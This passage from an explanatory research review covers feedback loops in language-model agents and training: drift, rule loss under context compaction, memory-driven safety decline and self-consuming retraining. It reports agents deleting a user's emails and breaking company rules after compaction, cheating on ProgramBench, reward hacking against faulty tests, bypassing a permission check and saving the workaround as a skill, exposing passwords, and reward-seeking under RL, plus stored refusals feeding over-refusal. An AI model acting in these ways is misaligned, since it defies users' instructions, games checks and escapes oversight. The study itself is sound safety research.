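| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

The two strongest models lost little, and nothing on some other competitions. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that good open models solve only some of the time, so the drops would probably be smaller on easier problems.

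A closer analysis used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A solution can be drawn as a tree, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different two solutions are. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch, so the models were reusing parts of its structure. They still did this when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, and accuracy on most tasks remained well below its original level.

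The same feedback can make self-refinement harmful. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own attempt, but improved when it took a majority vote among independent attempts. Cheng and colleagues also trained the model to start afresh whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. With one wrong draft in its context, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 18% to 41%, still short of the 52% it achieved without a draft. However, the trained model used correct drafts less well.

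The Qwen3 models avoided self-conditioning in the running-total task but were still subject to contextual drag. This is probably because a failed proof contains a line of argument that the model can copy, while a wrong total contains nothing to copy when the next step is to look up a number and add it. An agent's old plans and code are more like the failed proof, since they also contain material the model can copy.

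### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that models moved away from their instructions by a limited amount and then stayed there. They compared each tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had read the same conversation. If q gives the tested model's probabilities for the next text y, and p gives the reference model's, the divergence between them is

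K = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

K is zero when the two models agree exactly. Dongre and colleagues describe its path from one turn to the next as

Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ + g(Kₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

where g is a systematic push up or down, η is random noise of limited size, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is negative whenever K is high, K fluctuates around a fixed level. The recurrence does not guarantee this, so they looked for it in the data by fitting a straight line to the changes:

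Kₜ₊₁ − Kₜ = a + sKₜ + noise.

A negative slope s means K tends to fall after a high value. The estimated equilibrium, where the average change is zero, is −a/s.

These estimates come from eight-turn conversations in which a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Later turns added conflicting requests, such as one for a personal anecdote. Some conversations included reminders of the original rules at turns 3 and 6.

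| Model | Reminders | Slope s | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |

Reminders lowered the estimate for the smaller LLaMA model but raised it slightly for the larger one. The two rows for GPT-4.1 compare the model with itself, so the divergence should be close to zero. An equilibrium of 1.8 therefore gives some idea of the measurement error.

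The slopes are weaker evidence of a restoring force than they look. If each turn's K were a fresh random draw around the same average, a high value would usually precede a more ordinary one, and the slope would be −1, close to what Dongre and colleagues found for LLaMA-3.1-70B. At the other extreme, a slope of −2.44 implies that Kₜ₊₁ = 42.9 − 1.44Kₜ. Any deviation from the equilibrium of 17.6 would then change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the conversation would move away from equilibrium.

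The regression can even yield an equilibrium when none exists. If K really grew by 1 every turn, with independent noise of standard deviation 4, the noise would hide the growth, and eight turns would typically give a slope of about −0.9 and an "equilibrium" about 1 above the average of the observed values.

Dongre and colleagues also used τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations in which an agent books flights or handles orders. Divergence again stayed within a narrow range, and reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. However, the tested models played the customers, so these results do not directly concern tool-using agents.

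### Telling a high plateau from slow growth

The findings can be reconciled. Sinha and colleagues set the share of mistakes in the history and measured the chance of another, which amounts to tracing the curve a + bx. Dongre and colleagues let conversations run and measured where they ended up. A loop can have strong feedback and still level off, as the example with b = 0.8 does at 10%. The level can be high even when the loop is bounded, and with b = 0.98 it would be 100%.

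Divergence from the reference model and accumulated damage are also different measures. An agent that breaks the same rule at every turn may stay at a constant divergence while the damage accumulates. If the reference model drifts in the same direction as the agent, the divergence will not show the drift.

A loop that eventually levels off can look for a long time as if it will keep growing. In the example with b = 0.8, an agent with a clean start has a 2% error rate on its first step. The average rate rises to 5.7% after 10 steps, 7.3% after 100 and 8.3% after 1,000, and eventually levels off at 10%. To halve the remaining gap, the total number of steps has to grow 32-fold, because each new step hardly changes a long history.

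Running the agent for longer is therefore a slow way to find the plateau. Developers could instead start some runs with a clean history and others with a history containing many mistakes. If half of the first 100 steps were wrong, the error rate in the example would fall from 42% to about 30% by step 1,000, while the rate in clean runs kept rising. If the two groups' error rates move toward each other, that suggests a plateau between them. If both rates rise, any plateau must be higher. If they move apart, there may be two plateaus, with the starting history determining which one the agent reaches. Each group would need many runs, because noise in a single run can hide the trend.

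Repetition may give an earlier warning of failure. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied a boundary case where the weights also change during the run. Every five steps, their software used text from the run, such as the agent's latest message, to train a small add-on to the model. In failed runs of Qwen3.5-9B, the overlap between current and earlier training text rose early and stayed high, while successful runs kept producing new text. Giving repeated phrases less weight in training raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 53.1% to 55.7%, a gain about as large as its standard error.

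### Goals and rules that drop out of the context

An agent can also drift because something useful has left the window. Goal drift is a lasting departure from the agent's assigned objective, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) links it to pressure from the context. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent that played a video game while separate software stored its plan. Removing the store raised the share of steps on which the agent abandoned the plan from 0% to 100%. This evidence is weak because it comes from two usable runs of one game, and because the agent never saw the plan against which Arjmandi scored it.

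The evidence on compaction, the replacement of a long history with a summary, is much stronger. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the agent OpenClaw had deleted the inbox of a user, Summer Yue, who had told it to ask first. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. In a post that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction.

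Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to suggest emails for deletion but not act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. One possible reason deletions continued is that a summary can change the description of the task as well as omit a rule. In one session, the summary did both, and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

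Newer and stronger models also lose rules when their context is compacted. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on requests that a company rule prohibited. With the rule in view, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of cases. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

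Chen then separated the loss of the rule from the other effects of a long history. GLM-5.1 always followed the rule in a long, uncompacted context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

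Violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose most, by 50 percentage points. The increase was 6 points for rules on matters such as leaking passwords, which models often refuse to do anyway. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software did not compact. Copying the rule back into the context after every compaction also reduced violations to zero, using about 47 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or less).

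An agent on a long task may compact its history dozens of times, and each new summary draws on the one before. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. Three rules forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet or submit work that is not its own. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the prompt included an instruction to keep the user's constraints.

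Once a rule has left the summary, nothing in the run puts it back, just as nobody repairs the damaged test file. If every compaction removed each surviving rule with the same probability as the first did, about 2.9 rules would be gone by the tenth. The observed loss was slower, perhaps because the models differed. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.7 rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

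Little of this shows up in task scores. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction earlier, and therefore more often, and found no measurable change in scores for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on one benchmark, in which agents reproduce research papers. An agent can recover most of what it needs to finish the task by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

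The cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the rules to be lost, because an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it in a summary.

### When feedback rewards the wrong program

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to assess. It can happen during a run, while the model's weights stay fixed, if an agent keeps revising its work to satisfy faulty feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) created such feedback for 184 programming problems by swapping the expected outputs of two tests. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could then revise the program. Hidden tests with correct answers measured whether the program worked.

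In this loop, the program determines the next feedback. A correct program fails only the two faulty tests, so its feedback is always misleading. To pass every visible test, a program must give wrong answers on those two. Revision can therefore turn a correct program into a faulty one and then stop.

All six models that Chen and colleagues tested got worse over successive revisions. GPT-5 often followed the faulty test in one round and reversed the change in the next, so its accuracy went up and down. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy kept falling, though it kept rising when all the tests were sound. For most models, the most common failure was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong answer seemed right. Few models wrote special code for the faulty test, which would have been easier to spot.

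Training on correct feedback made some models more vulnerable to faulty feedback. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to repair its programs using test results, and its reward-hacking errors rose from 229 to 855. Adding examples with faulty tests to the training data reduced the errors to 85. With those examples, the model's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the revisions despite the faulty tests, whereas without them it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. The added examples also slightly reduced its accuracy on a separate set of problems with sound tests, perhaps because it had become more reluctant to act on any feedback.

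## Feedback across tasks through stored memory

An agent's context disappears when a run ends, but the notes it saves can influence later runs, including runs on unrelated tasks. Some developers use such notes to let an agent improve with practice without changing its weights. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) calls this a non-parametric loop and defines it without assuming that the agent improves.

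### The memory loop

For the coding agent from the start, one trip round the loop might look like this:

1. Act. The agent fixes a bug in the code that parses dates.
2. Record. The software saves the trajectory, meaning the sequence of actions and results, and notes whether the task succeeded.
3. Distil. A model reads the trajectory and writes a short lesson, such as "dates in this project put the day first".
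4. Store. The software adds the lesson to memory, perhaps merging it with older ones.
5. Retrieve. When a new task arrives, the software finds the few lessons that look most relevant and puts them in the context window.
6. Act again. The agent works with those lessons in view, which produces the next trajectory.

The memory's contents, M, play the part of θ, and D(M) is the distribution of trajectories that the agent produces when it has M to draw on. One round of the loop is

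M(next) = U(M, e), with e drawn from D(M),

where U stands for distilling and storing. No step minimizes an explicit loss, so the feedback strength ρ is undefined and, as with the agent's notes earlier, performative stability has no exact counterpart. A workable substitute is to say that a memory has settled when further rounds no longer change what the agent does on a fixed set of test tasks, even if the memory itself keeps growing.

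### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Lessons from harmless tasks can make an agent more willing to carry out harmful ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models whose memories held only experience from harmless tasks. In one design, the software built the memory from 812 tasks on simulated websites and then froze it. In the other, the agent kept adding lessons from its own successes and failures as it worked. In both, the agent could read three stored items at each step.

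Zhao and colleagues then measured how often the agents carried out requests from BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for web-browsing agents. The last column shows a control for context length, in which they removed the lessons and padded the standing instructions by the same amount.

| Model | No memory | Frozen memory | Growing memory | Padded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 51% | 38% |
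| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 76% | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 73% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 79% | 68% |

The frozen memory raised the unsafe rate for all seven models, although with only 100 requests, a 6-point change for one model could be partly luck. It did the same on two other benchmarks, by 2 to 7 points on a broader set of web tasks and by 3 to 12 points on household tasks in a simulated home. Padding the instructions had little effect, so the content of the lessons matters more than the length of the prompt.

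The lessons look harmless. One advised the household agent to identify and activate key components, such as lighting. When a user asked the agent to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this lesson and planned to do so. Annotators examined the cases where adding lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On BrowserART, for every model, they attributed at least 80% of these cases to lessons about how to complete tasks.

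In the rest of the cases, agents had seemed safe only because their output was malformed, and they learned the right format from the lessons. This accounted for 18% to 39% of the changed cases on the household tasks, so part of the measured loss of safety there is a gain in competence.

In the household tests, Qwen3-14B was consistently less safe with seven or nine retrieved lessons than with one or three, although each lesson was harmless.

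### Has the loop settled?

In the runs with a growing memory, unsafe rates rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. Zhao and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps. Its unsafe rate on the broader web benchmark rose from about 52% to just over 55%, which they describe as a continued decline in safety. Each of these measurements used 657 test cases and so has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell whether the rate was still rising or had levelled off at 55%.

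The plateau could be convergence to a stable but unsafe point, as with the agent that settled at disabling tests in 2% of its runs, but the evidence for this is incomplete. A flat curve doesn't show that the memory has stopped changing. The agent reads only three lessons at a time, so new lessons may eventually just replace similar old ones, and the cap alone would limit how far behaviour could move. Nobody tested whether the unsafe rates would converge if the loop started from very different memories.

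An agent with a frozen memory has no feedback through that memory, because nothing it does can alter what is stored. Yet for the five models with results for both designs, the average unsafe rate rose from 41.2% to 52.8% with a frozen memory and to 53.4% with a growing one. Most of the increase may therefore come from having lessons about completing tasks at all, with little added by feedback. The comparison is rough, because the two designs also differ in how they write lessons and in how many tasks they learn from.

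If so, the stateful theory, with the memory as part of the world's state, describes the plateau better than retraining does. The harmful test requests were outside the loop, so their results never entered memory, and nothing in the process pushed the unsafe rate back down.

A rising violation curve can also result from changes in the tasks. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, covering the months before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated over time, but they also did so for an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

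To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of the memory at different ages and gave each copy the same test requests. They counted a violation only if the same model without memory answered safely and the unsafe content could be traced to a stored item. In simulated records from a medical practice and a university office, the violation rate still rose with the age of the memory. It reached 30% to 50% in systems that searched their whole history and stayed at 10% to 20% in one that kept only recent items. The test requests had already caused at least one system to fail, so everyday rates would be lower. Most of the rise remained when the researchers shuffled the order of past interactions.

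A second experiment used agents with access to files and a command line. Each agent had a note from an earlier task, such as a routine for checking that a service was running, that would expose passwords if followed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept that note the same and surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary notes about other work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords more often as the memory grew, and no agent pointed out the problem. These tests cover the half of the loop from memory to action. The interactions that filled the memories came from prepared scripts, so the agents' behaviour could not change later interactions.

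### How an error outlives the rule that caused it

An agent's actions also affect its later memory. Suppose the note about dates is wrong and someone deletes it after a month. By then, the project's records contain dozens of runs in which the agent put the day first. The next time a model draws lessons from those records, it may write the same wrong rule again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and cites performative prediction as a related feedback loop.

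Wang and colleagues split one pass of the process into three probabilities: q is the chance that the records being distilled come from runs in which the agent had a faulty rule in view, α is the chance that the new rule is then faulty as well, and η is the chance that the system then stores it. The chance that all three happen is qαη. Maintenance can lower any of the three, and they stress that α is not a growth rate.

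A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how such errors could feed back. Let s be the share of faulty rules in memory, and suppose that the agent retrieves k rules at random for each task, so that q = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Let a new rule be faulty 2% of the time if the agent saw no faulty rule, and 22% of the time if it saw at least one. If new rules gradually replace old ones, the share settles where

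s = 0.02 + 0.2q.

When the agent retrieves one rule per task, 2.5% of the memory ends up faulty. This rises to 4.7% with three rules, 10.5% with five and 19% with nine. Retrieving more rules strengthens the feedback because each extra rule is another chance of retrieving a faulty one.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose keeping the trajectories and discarding the rules. For each task, their system retrieves similar past runs and either shows them to the agent or has a model distil guidance from them. The system deletes that guidance after the task. They compared this design with three others on household, shopping and science tasks, using three models. Every system went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted new tasks with its memory frozen.

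| What the memory keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Trajectories and distilled rules | 49.3% |
| Distilled rules only | 49.0% |

A more direct test changed only whether the system kept its guidance after use. Discarding the guidance raised success rates in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where its success rate was 54.7% when guidance was discarded and 26.7% when it was kept. With no memory at all, its success rate was 29.3%.

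These results show that stored rules can do harm, but not that bad rules lead to more bad rules, since a single bad rule does harm whenever the agent rereads it. The evidence that bad rules lead to more of them is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of six settings, rules descended from flagged ones were more likely to be flagged too, by as much as 55 percentage points. However, hard tasks could produce the same pattern, since they attract particular rules and also fail more often. The group sizes are also not reported. All of this evidence concerns task failure, which is not necessarily unsafe.

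### Biased feedback from users

An agent's memory can also include people's reactions. Someone whose headache goes away after a strong coffee may thank the agent for suggesting the coffee and complain about advice to see a doctor. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 108 requests for advice and 83 tasks involving tools. Each model started with a memory that mixed sound entries with misleading ones, and faced three rounds of related requests. After every round, the software added the model's response to memory. In half of the runs, it also added feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution.

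The table gives the average share of unsafe responses, calculated from the results for individual models. (The text of the paper gives some slightly different averages.)

| Task | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Advice | Biased | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tools | None | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tools | Biased | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

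The rates are high from the first round because the experimenters had already contaminated the memory. The rates for advice then stay flat unless there is biased feedback. In the third round, GPT-5's unsafe rate was 59% without biased feedback and 78% with it.

The rise in the tool tasks is harder to interpret. When Xie and colleagues ran two of the models on these tasks without memory, the models' unsafe rates still rose from about 78% to 89%. The later requests were probably harder, so the fair comparison is within a round. In the third round, biased feedback added about 10 points for advice and 6 for tools. Three rounds are too few to show whether the effect would level off.

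### Skills, tools and the rules for updating them

Some agents also rewrite their own tools, workflows and skills (stored procedures that the agent can call by name). *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, compares two coding agents that both bypass a permission check to finish a job. The first keeps nothing from the episode, while the second saves the workaround as a skill, gets a high score for completing the task and reuses the skill in later work.

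Which skills stay in memory depends on how the system selects them. If two candidate skills lead to harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time, picking one at random gives an average of 20%. A system that tests only for speed may always pick the second, which gives 30%. Gong and colleagues suggest measuring this difference, here 10 percentage points, by keeping the rejected candidates and testing them too.

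*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that agents lose abilities they had already mastered as they adapt to new tasks, whether they adapt by changing their workflows, skills, memory or weights. This finding is about competence, but a habit of checking permissions could fade in the same way.

A few systems can revise the procedure that decides which changes to accept. If an agent drops a security check from this procedure, the omission affects every later update. In the notation above, U then changes from round to round, so an argument that a fixed U leads to a stable memory no longer applies.

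### Where to cut the loop

Developers can filter lessons before they enter memory. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each new rule before storing it, which raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. In the simple model with five rules per task, a filter that stops only half of the faulty rules reduces their share from 10.5% to 2%, because each faulty rule it stops would have helped produce others. Yet permanently adding the approved rules to the system that normally discards its guidance lowered success from 56% to 44%.

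*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that systems that keep whatever led to success will keep it whether or not it is safe. A filter for harmful content would also let through the lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, since each was harmless alone. A better check might compare how the agent responds to a fixed set of harmful requests with and without the new lessons in memory. Gong and colleagues recommend testing updates in a separate copy of the system and leaving approval to something the agent cannot modify.

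Other remedies act at retrieval, and the simplest is to retrieve fewer items. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the request with the retrieved items before the agent responds, looking for signs of a violation such as another patient's details. It caught 97% to 98% of violations, but its scores imply that around half of its alarms were false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the agent simply answers without memory after each one, but less so if a person has to review them.

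Xie and colleagues gave the agent a tool for correcting misleading memory entries as it read them, along with web search for the advice tasks. In the third round with biased feedback, this lowered the unsafe rate for advice from 85.5% to 49.9%, compared with 69.6% for a prompt that told the model to be careful. For tool tasks, the unsafe rate fell only from 90.1% to 81.9%. Most models became worse at spotting misleading entries as the rounds went on.

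Expiry limits how long a mistake can last. The office assistant that kept only recent items had a flat violation rate, and discarding rules after each task is the most extreme form of expiry. Old trajectories can still bring an error back, so developers who delete a bad rule may also have to remove the runs it influenced. Expiry also removes useful entries. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* points out that once a system has pruned a safety rule, later versions have no sign that it existed. An attacker can cause this by adding many near-copies of the rule, so that the software merges or prunes the original. Protecting entries with a good record helps to preserve ability, and in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* it cut the average loss on earlier tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%. A rarely used safety rule may have no such record, so it is safer to keep it outside the memory that the agent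 edits.

Finally, developers can keep the feedback loop but change which experiences are stored in memory. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the benign lessons, as refusals, completed harmful tasks or a mixture. The completed tasks made agents less safe over time. Refusals largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests and so succeeded at fewer ordinary tasks. The mixture gave results in between. Memories of refusing seem to make agents more likely to refuse, much as memories of acting make them more likely to act. If an agent also stored its mistaken refusals, over-refusal could reinforce itself.

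## Feedback through retraining and through other agents

Performative prediction applies most directly when developers retrain a model on data the model helped to produce. Suppose a recommender built on a language model shows users film A in a share x of cases and film B in the rest, then trains on their clicks. If users click on either film half of the time, A's share of the clicks is also x. A model that learns to show films in proportion to their clicks therefore keeps the split it started with, and its developers can't tell from the clicks alone that users like both films equally. If users click on A just 10% more often than on B, the odds of showing A (its share divided by B's) grow by 10% with every retraining, and B's share shrinks toward zero.

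Developers can correct for this by dividing each film's clicks by the number of times the recommender showed it. This correction is harder to make for text because a language model's output may reach later training data through web pages, code and saved conversations, usually without a record of what else the model might have written.

### Training on a model's own output

In a self-consuming loop, each generation of a model trains partly on the output of earlier generations. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) reviews earlier experiments with three versions of this loop: training only on synthetic data, adding synthetic data to a fixed set of real data, and adding new real data every generation. Only the version with new real data did not lose quality. Other researchers found that a fixed set of real data can be enough if the share of synthetic data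 is low. They used techniques from performative stability to prove that the model's parameters converge.

An example shows why the share matters so much. Suppose reviewers keep 60% of the outputs that contain a phrase and 50% of the others. The odds of the phrase among the kept outputs are then 1.2 times the odds among all outputs. Developers mix the kept outputs with human text, in which 0.1% of passages contain the phrase, and the next model uses the phrase as often as it appears in its training data.

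| Share of human text | Long-run use of the phrase |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

While the phrase is rare, each generation multiplies its use by 1.2 times the share of synthetic text. That factor is 1.08 with 10% human text and 0.96 with 20%, so the phrase's use keeps growing only in the first case. Even then, it takes more than 40 generations to reach 5% of outputs, and developers who checked only a few generations would see very little increase.

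In this example, the model's output changes the training text but doesn't affect the people who use the model. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also included how users respond. For example, if a model serves one group of users badly, that group may send fewer queries, and the next training set will contain less of their data. The researchers could not get real user data from commercial systems, so they controlled the feedback themselves. They studied ordinary retraining and incremental fine-tuning, in which developers keep adjusting the latest model instead of starting again.

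Across three tasks, the loop increased preference bias (a lean towards certain kinds of output) but decreased disparate bias (a difference in how the model treats different groups). The decrease is surprising, given the example of the badly served group. It is not necessarily an improvement, since a gap can also shrink when service gets worse for everyone. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 65% for one group and from 60% to 55% for another, the gap halves. Because the feedback was artificial, the experiments show which way each bias can move but not how strongly real users push it.

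As a remedy, Wang and colleagues used rejection sampling, which scores candidate outputs with a reward and keeps only those that score well for training, so the result depends entirely on what the reward favours. In the earlier example, a filter that kept 40% of the outputs containing the phrase, instead of 60%, would shrink the phrase's odds by a fifth each generation.

### How the goblins spread

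The goblin habit came from a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that tended to favour mentions of creatures. OpenAI found that this personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The company also compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

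OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The reuse of outputs described earlier happened during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses.

Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026. But GPT-5.5, which launched without it, used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. A loop through training data would have this effect, because the habit could continue without its original cause. The faulty reward could also explain the increase, because OpenAI found it too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5's training.

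OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so it would be unclear which change caused any later decline in those words. To separate the two effects, a developer could train two copies of a model with the faulty reward in place and filter the reused outputs for only one of them. The filter would need some care, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

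### Which traits training selects

Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of generating, scoring and learning many times within one training run. In GRPO, a common method, a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The method calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

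*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation inspired by population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. If a behaviour appears in a share x of the answers and those answers have a mean advantage A, the logarithm of its weight in the model grows in each batch by

κη · x · A,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. Suppose that answers with the behaviour have an advantage g higher than answers without it. Advantages average to zero, so the two groups of answers have mean advantages of g(1 − x) and −gx. Their log-weights therefore change by equal and opposite amounts, and the logarithm of the behaviour's odds grows by

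2κη · g · x(1 − x).

The factor x(1 − x) is 0.25 for a behaviour that appears in half of the answers and about 0.01 for one that appears in 1% of them. With the same advantage, the rare behaviour's frequency therefore grows about 25 times more slowly, and a behaviour that never appears cannot spread. The report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its later frequency better than the initial frequency alone.

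A trait can also spread without earning any reward. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on the quality of an action. Traits that tended to occur with high quality still became more common, and traits that tended to occur with low quality became rarer, so a developer could not predict these changes from the reward function alone. The results closely matched the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate the effect of selection on a trait from the trait's covariance with success.

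Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward and then does that.

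Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps, and a behaviour's weight grows by 1% whenever a step rewards it. In each environment, some local trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. With only one environment, every step rewards both, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the run is divided equally among ten environments, each trick is rewarded in only 100 steps, while reward-seeking is rewarded in all 1,000. Reward-seeking then ends up about eight times as common as each trick. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off, in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win.

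There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, though not in every model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions tended more toward what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Both studies compared versions with more and less training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

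### Learners that share a world

When several learners share an environment, each one's model can affect the data the others train on. Two navigation apps, for example, may send drivers along the same roads and then retrain on traffic that both have influenced. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues developed the theory for such cases in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, which first appeared in 2022. Each learner i deploys a model θᵢ and receives data from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on all n models.

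The models form a performatively stable equilibrium if no learner could do better on the data it now receives:

Riskᵢ(θᵢ, Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ)) ≤ Riskᵢ(θᵢ′, Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ)) for every learner i and every θᵢ′.

Each learner takes both its data and the other learners' models as given. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner still takes the others' models as given but accounts for its own effect on the data:

Riskᵢ(θᵢ, Dᵢ(θᵢ, others)) ≤ Riskᵢ(θᵢ′, Dᵢ(θᵢ′, others)) for every learner i and every θᵢ′.

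With a single learner, these conditions reduce to performative stability and performative optimality.

Repeated retraining converges to a stable equilibrium if the data respond weakly enough to all the models together. It is not enough that each learner would settle on its own. Suppose that two learners retrain according to

θ₁(next) = 1 + 0.5θ₁ + 0.6θ₂,

θ₂(next) = 1 + 0.5θ₂ + 0.6θ₁.

Without the terms that link them, both would settle at 2. With those terms, both grow without limit (0, 1, 2.1, 3.31, ...) because the effective feedback is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

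Weak links can add up in the same way. If each learner affects each of the others with a strength of 0.05, six learners settle at 4 and ten settle at 20. With an eleventh, the total reaches 1 and the values grow without limit. A test of one agent or a small team can therefore miss an instability that appears in a larger team.

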